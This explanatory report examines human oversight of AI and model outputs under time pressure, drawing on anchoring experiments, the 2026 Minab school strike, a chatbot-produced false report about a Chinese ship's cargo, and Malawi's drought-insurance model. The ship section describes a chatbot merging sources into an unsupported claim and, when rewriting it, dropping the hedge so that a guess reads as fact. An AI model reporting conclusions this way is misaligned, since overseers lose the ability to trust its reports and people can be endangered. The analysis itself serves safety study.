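Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer can keep them from anchoring on it. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, this raised the average time per puzzle from 76 to 79 seconds when there was no timer. Under time pressure, it raised the average from 41 to 55 seconds. Participants followed flawed advice 44% of the time instead of 59%, but their scores were about the same.

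At those speeds, a person working continuously would finish about 88 puzzles an hour with immediate advice, or 65 if made to give a first answer. About 40% of the recommendations were flawed, and the person would follow roughly 21 flawed ones with immediate advice and 12 after giving a first answer. Requiring a first answer would therefore mean following about nine fewer flawed recommendations an hour, but also finishing 23 fewer puzzles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the unfinished cases.

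Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice takes extra time, which may be more worthwhile for some people and cases than for others. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, participants who relied heavily on the AI scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately. Those who relied on it less did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. An organisation could require a first judgement only from people who rely heavily on the AI, and only on hard cases, but it would need a way to recognise those cases before reviewing them.

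Requiring people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's does not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people reading X-rays saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after making their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that the time spent did not differ between the two arrangements, but warn that experts may ignore good advice after working out an answer themselves. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnoses whether doctors received it as a first or a second opinion.

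Kokje and colleagues tested a time-saving design that showed people the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. Participants could move on whenever they and the AI agreed. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows what happened to the AI's wrong predictions.

| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted the wrong advice after seeing it | 28% | 12% |
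| Person had already made the same mistake | – | 26% |
| Wrong answers in total | 28% | 38% |

Participants were better at resisting wrong advice when they had already committed to a different answer. But the check ended if their answer matched the AI's, so they had no second chance to correct mistakes they shared with it. Overall accuracy was 93.2% when they answered first and 92.3% when they saw the advice immediately, a difference that was not statistically significant.

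Agreement between a person and a model is weaker evidence that they are right if both learned from the same records. A forecaster who has never seen a flood in a valley may agree with a model whose training data contain no flood there. Making the forecaster decide before seeing the model's output would not help, because both lack the same information.

### More outputs than people can check

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs an hour, of which 20 are wrong. Five reviewers need six minutes for each check, so each of them can check ten outputs an hour, and together they check 50. If they choose outputs at random, the average number of errors they meet is

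50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1

The other 19 errors go unreviewed, even if the reviewers recognise every error they see. In about 35% of hours, the reviewers would see no errors at all and could easily conclude that the system is working well, although it produced 20 wrong outputs in that hour.

Better judgement alone would catch few additional errors. Reviewers who recognised 65% of the errors they saw would catch an average of 0.65 an hour. The 65% is about the rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept a correct answer when given wrong advice. Recognising every error they saw would raise the average to one an hour. Checking all 1,000 outputs would take 100 reviewers.

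Faster checks would cover more outputs, but reviewers would probably make more mistakes. Suppose that with six minutes per check, they catch 90% of errors and never wrongly change a correct output, but with one minute, they catch only half of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs.

| Time per check | Outputs checked | Errors met | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
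| 6 minutes | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 300 | 6 | 3 | about 6 |

The fast reviewers catch more than three times as many errors but create twice as many as they remove. That could be worthwhile if each error they catch would have left a family without a warning and each one they create only sends an unnecessary text message. If the errors they create cancel real warnings, faster checks would make the service more dangerous. These rates are invented, so a real service would have to measure its own at the speed its staff work.

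### How far laboratory results carry over

Researchers can measure errors in laboratory tasks because they know the right answers. Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles also put all the necessary information on the screen. During a flood, the person checking a map may have to phone someone in the affected area or wait for a new image, and sometimes no one can provide the missing fact. People may therefore catch fewer wrong outputs in an emergency than in the laboratory, even if they are equally careful.

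Time pressure at work also differs from time pressure in experiments. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, not because each case has a time limit. Hua and colleagues report that target times for processing a traveller at passport control can be 40 to 70 seconds, far longer than the two seconds in their experiment's hardest condition. But an officer may face a queue for hours, while their participants finished in about 22 minutes on average. A short experiment provides little evidence about a reviewer's attention at the end of a night shift.

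Other differences could make real reviewers better than the participants at catching wrong outputs. Many participants in the time-pressure experiments were online workers doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake. A flood forecaster may know a river's past behaviour, recognise an implausible reading and have a colleague to consult. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which suggests that such knowledge helps, but even experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates on average.

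The direction of these effects is therefore more likely to carry over to real decisions than their size. It is reasonable to expect that people in a hurry will check advice less thoroughly when they see it before making their own judgement, but not that an emergency centre's reliance on wrong advice will rise from 41% to 59%, as it did in the experiment with alien medicines. Real cases, including military decisions, have the stakes that experiments lack, but there is usually no record of what the same people would have decided without the AI.

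## What happened when decisions could not wait?

Two US military cases from 2026 show how wrong risk information can get past several people whose job is to check it. On 28 February, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. US target data still listed the school as part of a naval base. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo. Most public information about what went wrong comes from officials who spoke anonymously. In Malawi, by contrast, people had months to find out why a conventional crop model used for drought insurance missed a severe drought in 2016.

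### A school on a former naval base

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings of the naval division of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the school building was originally part of the IRGC compound but was separated from it between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was built, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances opened. The school also gained a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

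The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) dates the end of the building work slightly later, to 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school could also be found without satellite images. In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Stewart and Ali cite archived copies of the school's official website, which place it next to an IRGC compound.

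These facts are the best established in the case because outsiders can check the images and the website. They also suggest why the mistake was easy to overlook. The rest of the block was still a military site, which Just Security considers a lawful target. An analyst who checked only whether the IRGC still used the compound would have correctly concluded that it did, and the school would have stayed on the target list.

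### The label and the note about it

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies target data to US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American attack. According to Just Security, the DIA's data still labelled the school as part of the military installation in February 2026. Centcom officers reportedly used this label to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence. This account comes from news reports about a preliminary military inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

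This error differs from the gaps in disaster databases because the entry was complete. It was correct when someone made it, but the building later changed. A label such as "military compound" doesn't show whether it describes the site as it was last week or ten years ago.

The Los Angeles Times cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that a US government analyst had apparently noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so anyone who prepared targets from that database would not have seen the notes.

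Accounts differ on how specific the analyst was. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a note that one target was a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. A note about new walls would have justified checking the building again, whereas one identifying it as a school would have been reason to take it off the list at once.

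According to Just Security, the US military's joint targeting doctrine already required officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a target's earlier label. The danger of relying on old data was also known, because US forces reportedly used an outdated map when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI programme, Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

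### Why several checks missed the school

A proposed target normally passes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Suppose five reviewers each overlook a wrong target half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

But if all five rely on the same label, they are likely to make the same mistake. If the other four simply repeat the first reviewer's conclusion, the chance remains 50%. Just Security makes this point about the military lawyers. A legal review that started from the DIA's classification could not have revealed that the classification was wrong.

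Satellite images could have provided independent evidence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military officials. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck the targets. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The software therefore helps only after someone becomes suspicious, and a reviewer who sees a single image of the site has little reason for suspicion. The former officials did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

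Another check, a review by the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, had recently become routine, though it was not mandatory. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team shrank from ten to one. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that no team member had reviewed the Minab site, and blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the building.

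### How much time was there?

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The officials said the government's demand for such a large opening attack left less time to settle the target list.

Even so, a basic check of every target may have been possible. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare an old satellite image with a recent one and search online for the address. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 167 hours, or about 12 hours for 14 people. Real checks may take longer, and some targets move or have no public address. But the school was a fixed building with a website, so it was among the easier targets to check.

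The school's record had also been wrong for at least nine years when planning began. Haste removed the last opportunities to correct the error, but earlier ones had passed when nobody was in a hurry. Experiments on time pressure do not cover this situation, because participants receive the wrong advice and the deadline together.

There may have been one more chance to intervene during the attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that two missiles struck the school and its grounds, while Just Security reports three. In Just Security's account, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. However, a munitions expert who examined images for Stewart and Ali thought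 the school and the base had been hit almost simultaneously. Someone might have been able to assess the first impact and stop the next missile if the gap was 40 minutes, but not if it was seconds.

### How many people died?

The published death tolls range from 150 to 180.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, quoted by Stewart and Ali | 150 students |
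| Los Angeles Times | more than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Just Security | at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents |
| Iranian authorities, quoted by Fox News | 168 to 180 |
| Sputnik, a Russian state news agency | more than 170 |

The counts differ partly because some cover only pupils and others include adults. They may also share a source. Stewart and Ali could not independently confirm the ambassador's figure, and the US government has not confirmed any toll. In the weeks after the strike, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that every figure came from the Iranian authorities and that the number of new graves did not match. The Los Angeles Times published its lower figure in September, after months of further reporting. Even by that count, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

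### Did AI contribute to the strike?

Centcom planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir Technologies. It combines more than 150 kinds of input, such as satellite images and radar data, and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that language-model tools such as Anthropic's Claude also searched the data and flagged potential targets. These reports describe the campaign as a whole, so they do not show that AI selected the school.

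Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame human error. They think the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, people failed to notice the changes in the images or to enter what they knew in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people.

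The officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation attribute a larger role to AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that staff had entered the Minab site in Maven with its old classification and that the site had emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. Some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the system because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

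Palantir rejects this criticism. A spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. The officials could not explain why Centcom staff had expected otherwise.

The difference between these expectations can be put in numbers. Suppose 0.5% of target labels are outdated, and staff believe that the software flags 80% of those and never flags a correct one. They would then conclude that the chance of an outdated label on a target without a flag is

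(0.005 × 0.2) / (0.005 × 0.2 + 0.995) ≈ 0.1%

If the software doesn't check for outdated labels, the lack of a flag provides no information, and the chance is still 0.5%. Staff would expect one outdated label among 1,000 targets when there were really five. This would be an omission error, which automation bias can produce even though the software gave no wrong advice about the label's age.

The two accounts of AI's role are mostly compatible. Both trace the error to a label that people had failed to update, but they differ on whether Maven made the error less likely to be corrected. The investigators' account deserves more weight on this point because it is later and comes from people who took part in the investigation, although they remain anonymous and their report is unpublished. Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike and largely describes how targeting normally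 works.

Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is harder to support. An internet search could have found the school, but the military was already using AI, and nobody has reported that the AI raised an alarm. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and that it has caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can check for such errors if someone designs it to, but it does not show that the new function would have found the analyst's 2019 remarks, which were in an unconnected system.

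### What have the investigations found?

Within days of the strike, military investigators believed that US forces were probably responsible. Munitions experts found the fragments consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. President Trump nevertheless first blamed Iran, and in July he told Fox News that it might never be possible to say what had happened.

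In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. Accounts of its progress conflict. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had put off the final phase for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes this as a delay to a review of the intelligence. But in September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the full investigation's report had been almost complete for several months. The two statements may refer to different reviews. The public still has no official explanation of how the label survived.

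In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

An earlier Just Security analysis was more cautious. It treats the failure to verify as a breach of the laws of war, but not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, and relying on an outdated database entry falls well short of that if nobody involved knew about the school. The analysis considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic for an individual officer, because that requires only a culpable failure to perform a known duty. The legal question therefore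 depends partly on what people at Centcom knew, which the unpublished report might reveal.

What counts as "feasible" also depends on how much time is available. Just Security argues that lack of time gives the military little excuse at Minab, because the building did not move and its new use was visible in public images. The law also requires an attacker to presume that a school serves no military purpose if there is doubt. But this rule protects a school only if someone doubts its military use, and an old label that looks current gives them no reason to.

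### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

At Minab, AI worked with an error that people had made earlier, but in another case from the same war, a chatbot apparently introduced the error. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

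Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the steps that CNN's sources described:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
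5. Military officials received the report and treated it as ordinary intelligence.

The chatbot's answer merged its sources, as chatbots often do. The second use of AI then removed a reason for caution by putting that answer into the usual report form. An experienced officer who recognizes a chatbot's reply might want to know what it was based on, but a report in the usual form looks like the work of an analyst who has already asked that question.

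A claim can become stronger when an AI rewrites it. Suppose a ship's manifest lists "high-speed rotors" and an intercepted message mentions an urgent delivery. The chatbot answers that the rotors "could be centrifuge parts", which a country would need to enrich uranium. When asked to write this up as a report, it writes, "The vessel is transporting centrifuge components." It has dropped the word "could", and neither source mentions a weapons programme. An officer who reads the final sentence cannot tell that it began as a guess.

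Using both open and secret intelligence may have made matters worse. When an analyst finds the same fact in a public record and an intercepted message, the two sources support each other. But a chatbot can combine one detail from each into a new conclusion that neither source independently supports. A finished report can describe both kinds of claim as based on open and secret sources.

The summaries of CNN's report disagree on who made the mistake. Hindustan Times says the chatbot misidentified the cargo, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst. Both descriptions are defensible, since the analyst passed on what the chatbot had produced, but they suggest different remedies. A better chatbot might make fewer such mistakes, and the analyst could have checked the answer against the manifest before sending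 anything.

### How the operation was stopped

Four people told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were reportedly in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

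These claims are weaker evidence than the number of articles about them suggests. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) and the other summaries all rely on CNN, which relied on unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The prediction of a war is one person's opinion, and a boarding could also have ended with an apology and a diplomatic protest.

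Officials caught the false report because they went back to the underlying information. Rereading the finished report, however carefully, would only have shown them a clear claim in the expected format. If officials always re-examine the sources before a boarding, they would probably catch the next false report too, but it might get through if they checked this time only because one officer happened to be suspicious.

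Intercepting a ship also allows more time than an air campaign. At a typical speed of 15 knots, a cargo ship covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so forces can often still reach it after spending a few hours on a check. Preparing to board takes several steps, and a commander can stop at any of them without harming anyone. The aircraft could return, so a late discovery was still useful, whereas at Minab the same discovery an hour after the strike could not save anyone.

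According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Some said the technology puts pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. Several sources thought younger analysts trusted it too readily. One said chatbots used elsewhere in the intelligence community had invented information. These are impressions, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the military produces or what share of them is wrong.

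### The drought that Malawi's insurance missed

Malawi had insured itself against drought through African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. Under this kind of insurance, a computer model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought has affected, and the government receives money if the estimate exceeds an agreed level. This is meant to be faster than waiting for officials to count failed harvests, but an error in the model can prevent a payment.

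The rains failed in the 2015–16 season, and Malawi's president declared a national disaster in April 2016. About 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, needed food aid. The model's estimate of the number affected was so low that Malawi at first received nothing. The estimate was low mainly because the model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes longer to ripen than the varieties many of them had planted. Its rainfall data were not the main problem, and it used no machine learning.

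To see why this matters, consider a simple drought index, the water a crop receives divided by the water it needs. Suppose maize needs 100 mm of rain a month, and four months bring 100, 40, 30 and 100 mm. For a variety that ripens in four months, the index is

(100 + 40 + 30 + 100) / 400 ≈ 68%

A variety that ripens in three months is finished before the good rain arrives, so its index is

(100 + 40 + 30) / 300 ≈ 57%

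If the insurance counts a harvest below 60% as failed, the same rainfall triggers a payment for the quick variety but not for the slow one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can miss a drought even when its rainfall data is accurate and its calculations are correct. Checking the satellite data or repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error.

The government's assessment of hunger contradicted the model, and fieldwork then established which kind of maize farmers were growing. With the corrected assumption, the model indicated a payment. African Risk Capacity agreed in November 2016 to pay about $8 million, little more than a dollar for each person in need. Malawi received the money in January 2017, nine months after the declaration and during the lean months before the next harvest, when many households have used up their stores.

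### Comparing the three cases

| | Minab school | Chinese ship | Malawi drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | outdated label kept by people | chatbot's identification of the cargo | wrong assumption about maize |
| Time available | years to correct the record, but little time for the final review | unknown, but enough for a late check | months |
| Who could have seen it | anyone who compared old and new images or found the school online | anyone who compared the claim with its sources | farmers and agricultural staff |
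| What exposed it | the strike, then images and missile fragments | a closer look shortly before the boarding | widespread hunger, then fieldwork |

In each case, the information that could have corrected the error existed before the decision, but the output people were using did not include it. The Minab label did not show the school's new walls, the intelligence report did not show how the chatbot had reached its conclusion, and the insurance model had no current data on the maize in the fields. More time would have helped little unless people had used it to check other sources.

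Time affected what happened after someone discovered the error. Malawi's government could dispute the result, wait for the fieldwork and still receive its money, although too late for many people. The forces near the Chinese ship could turn back. The people in the school could not object because they did not know their building was on a target list.

The opportunity to object depended on more than time. Even with a long deadline, a correction needs some way to reach the person who decides. Malawi had an insurance contract, its own count of hungry people and a strong financial reason to challenge the model. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 had years to spare, but the remarks went into a system that the people preparing targets did not use.

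AI's role also differed among the cases. AI was not involved in Malawi, it apparently produced the false claim about the ship, and at Minab it sped up work that relied on an old mistake. A ban on chatbots might therefore have prevented the false report about the ship, but it would not have corrected the school's label or the assumption about maize. Three cases also cannot show how often AI makes such errors more or less likely. Journalists and officials learned of these three because something exposed them, so the comparison leaves out errors that had no visible consequences.

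The ship shows how selective this exposure can be. If US forces had boarded it, they would have searched the cargo and discovered that the report was false. If the chatbot had instead described real weapons components as ordinary machinery, the military would have had no reason to send anyone to look.

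## What reduces undetected errors when there is no time to check?

If nobody can check an output during an emergency, people have to do some of the checking beforehand, and software has to do some of it at the time. Either kind of checking takes money or time, or causes extra false alarms, and most of the available measures fail for events that no one has recorded.

### Records that expire

An organisation can give each record a date by which someone must check it again. Suppose 1% of the buildings in a database change their use every year. If none of them changes back, the share of labels that are wrong t years after the last check is

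1 − 0.99^t

Without checks, 8.6% of labels are out of date after nine years, roughly how long the Minab school's label had been out of date. With yearly checks, the share never rises above 1%. At ten minutes per check, a yearly review of 10,000 buildings takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job.

A record should expire sooner if its subject changes faster. In this example, an organisation that tolerates 2% of its labels being outdated can check them every two years. A report that a road is passable during a flood may need to expire within the hour.

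In the example, 91% of the labels are still right even after nine years, so deleting all expired records would lose far more good information than bad. Staff can instead review expired records first and avoid using them for irreversible decisions.

Expiry dates fail if staff renew them without checking the label, or check it only against the old document it came from. There is also little evidence that expiry dates work. For example, nobody has published how many outdated records Palantir's new re-examination function misses.

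### Written limits on a model's use

Developers can also record the conditions under which they tested a model, such as the regions, hazards, range of values and number of severe events. SAPEA notes that a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology, sensors or historical data differ. SAPEA uses the term "operating decision domain" for the limits within which a system may act on its own while a person watches. It presents such limits as a design principle, not as a measure that experiments have shown to reduce errors.

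Software can apply part of a written limit without taking anyone's time. Suppose a developer tested a model on storms with up to 100 mm of rain in a day. If 150 mm is forecast, the software can compare the two numbers and attach a warning to the output. This only works if the tested range is documented, and SAPEA found that documentation for crisis tools is often informal or proprietary.

Limits on single variables can miss new combinations of familiar values. In the hurricane removal experiment, the training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa but none in a tropical cyclone, so a limit on pressure alone would not have flagged the strong storms.

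A broader alarm measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training examples, using all the variables together. If the developer sets the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it, a system that handles 1,000 ordinary inputs an hour will raise about ten unnecessary alarms an hour. The alarm can also fail to go off when it is needed. If a forecast begins while a storm is still weak, the input resembles the many weak storms in the training data, even if the storm later develops in a way those data don't include.

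### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range with a known error rate. The basic version needs past forecasts that were not used to train the model. Suppose a weather service has 99 such forecasts and wants ranges that contain the actual temperature 90% of the time.

1. It calculates the size of each of the 99 errors.
2. It sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which is 4°C in this example.
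3. It adds 4°C on either side of every new forecast, so 30°C becomes 26–34°C.

If the new forecast resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than 4°C, so the range contains the actual temperature with a probability of 90%. In general, for n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the service takes the error in place

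k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The probability that the range contains the true value, known as its coverage, is then at least k/(n + 1), and therefore at least 1 − α. This works for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model gets very wide ranges.

The ranges also provide a rule for when a system should abstain. Suppose a river floods at 5 metres. If tomorrow's range is 3.0 to 4.4 metres, the system can forecast no flood. If it is 4.2 to 5.6 metres, the system can report that the forecast is inconclusive, and a human forecaster takes over.

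### Why the guarantee lapses in an emergency

The proof assumes that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. Emergencies often break this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes what happens when hard cases are more common in use than in the calibration data, the past cases that set the width of the ranges. Suppose the ranges contain the truth in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If hard cases make up a tenth of the calibration data, coverage is

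0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If half of the cases in a disaster are hard, coverage falls to 70%. Analysts can give the hard calibration cases more weight to match the new mix, but they cannot do this for a type of event with no calibration cases. The error for such an event could be larger than all 99 past errors. The basic version would still give a range of the usual width, so the system might not abstain.

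The COVID-19 pandemic caused a shift of this kind. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared the scores that determine the method's output, using data from before and after the shift. On the tasks with the worst failures, the two sets of scores differed by 0.68 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

A newer version of the method keeps correcting itself. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied it to the AI models GenCast and AIFS-ENS and to NeuralGCM, which combines AI with physics. In its simplest form, the software adds a padding c to both ends of each 90% range. After a miss it increases c by 0.9η, and after a hit it reduces c by 0.1η, where η is a step size that the user chooses. One miss therefore cancels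 out nine hits. Adding up these steps over T forecasts gives

share of misses = α + (c at the end − c at the start) / (ηT)

If c stays within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the share of misses approaches the intended 10%. This proof does not assume exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average.

Asch and colleagues tested the method on global temperature and rainfall forecasts for 2022 to 2024. The models' original ranges were mostly too narrow. With the correction, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and within a tenth of a point after about a month. Two standard measures of forecast quality improved or hardly changed, so the correction did not improve coverage by making the ranges needlessly wide.

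The results for extremes were weaker. Asch and colleagues counted a value as extreme if it exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date, and they point out that the guarantee does not hold for such a subset. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved but remained imperfect, and coverage of extreme rainfall improved only marginally. Overall coverage can be high even when coverage of extremes is poor. If extremes make up 5% of days and the ranges fail on half of them, 92.1% coverage on the other days still gives 90% overall.

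An extreme by this definition occurs on about 18 days a year, so even these results are weak evidence about record-breaking events. The correction also comes too late for the event that prompts it, because forecasters learn the outcome of a five-day forecast five days later, when a miss can widen only the ranges of later forecasts.

### Bad days come together

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026), a preprint, examines how failures of such ranges are spread across days and places. It compares eight ways of building ranges for worldwide temperature forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based HRES model and a small neural network. When each place had its own range, the temperature in 2019–2021 fell within it close to 90% of the time on average, which was the target.

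The share of places where the outcome fell within the predicted range varied from day to day, with about 3 to 10 times the variance expected if misses in different places were independent. After a miss in one place, another miss there was more likely the next day. Most of the extra variance came from days with large errors across much of the globe. Trying to predict those days improved the standard score for ranges by at most 0.6%.

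Global coverage almost never fell more than ten percentage points below the target. But the study's grid cells are more than 600 km wide at the equator, and the study does not cover rain or wind. Coverage for a single country could drop much further on a bad day.

Clustering also affects the people who take over when a system abstains. Suppose again that a system produces 1,000 outputs an hour, 20 of them wrong, and that reviewers can check 50. If the system refers 50 cases that include 12 of the errors, the reviewers see all 12, whereas they would expect to find only one by checking 50 outputs at random. But during an unfamiliar storm, when checks are most useful, the system might refer 400 cases, and the reviewers could check only one in eight.

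### Two sources with the same gap

A second source can catch what the first one misses. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now suppose that half of each system's misses come from a gap in data they share, such as valleys where nobody reports floods. This gap contains 5% of all dangers, and both systems miss every one of them. Each system also misses another 5% of all dangers, which is 5/95 of those outside the gap. If these other misses are independent, the share that both miss is

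0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95)² ≈ 5.3%

A third system with the same gap would bring almost no further improvement.

| Number of systems | Dangers that all of them miss, if independent | The same, with the shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

AI weather models could realistically share the same gaps, since they mostly learn from the ERA5 dataset and tended to fail on the same record-breaking events. A river gauge reading or a phone call to someone in the area would probably add more information than another model trained on the same data.

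An analyst can estimate the overlap by counting how many known dangers both systems missed. When each system misses ten of 100 known dangers, the expected overlap is one if their misses are independent and about five with the shared gap. But the count covers only recorded dangers, so if the test records omit the same valleys, the systems will look more independent than they are.

A second source also adds false alarms if the agency acts whenever either system raises an alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, suppose each system wrongly flags 5% of the safe cases and all errors are independent. The agency then catches 99 dangers instead of 90, but false alarms rise from 495 to about 965. If it acts only when both systems raise an alarm, false alarms fall to about 25, but it misses 19 dangers instead of 10. The choice depends on how harmful missed dangers and false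 alarms are.

### Showing how old the information is

A system can show the provenance of its data beside the output, where a user might notice it. A single date is not enough, because a target list from this morning can contain a label from 2013. A useful display would show the age of the oldest item that could change the decision and what its date refers to, because someone may have edited a building's file long after anyone last looked at the building.

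A warning helps only if people read it. Xiao and colleagues tested their system's warnings about missing data in the Texas disaster database. They scored whether a warning appeared in the answer, but not whether anyone read it or decided differently because of it.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people in a hurry read a record's date before acting on it. The closest evidence comes from the dermatologists, who often gave up correct answers when a chatbot's citations seemed to support its wrong answer. A recent date could likewise make people more confident in a false claim. Reading the dates on 1,000 targets would also take one person 83 minutes, at five seconds each.

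Software can enforce a limit without relying on the reader. Xiao and colleagues' system rejects any query that uses a blocked table, and a targeting program could refuse an expired label in the same way until someone renews it. But this would also delay decisions based on old labels that are still correct, and staff under pressure might renew labels in bulk in response.

### Choosing the default action in advance

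When nobody can examine an alarm, an agency still has to do something. The cost-loss rule compares two options. Protective action costs C whether or not the danger occurs. Doing nothing leads to an avoidable loss L if it does, which happens with probability p. Acting is cheaper on average when

C < p × L, or p > C/L

If sandbags cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, the threshold for using them is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a model gives a probability of 3% when the true figure is 8%. The expected loss appears to be 0.6, less than the cost of the sandbags, so the agency does nothing, but the real expected loss is 1.6. Over 100 such decisions, the agency would lose about 160 to save 100 on sandbags.

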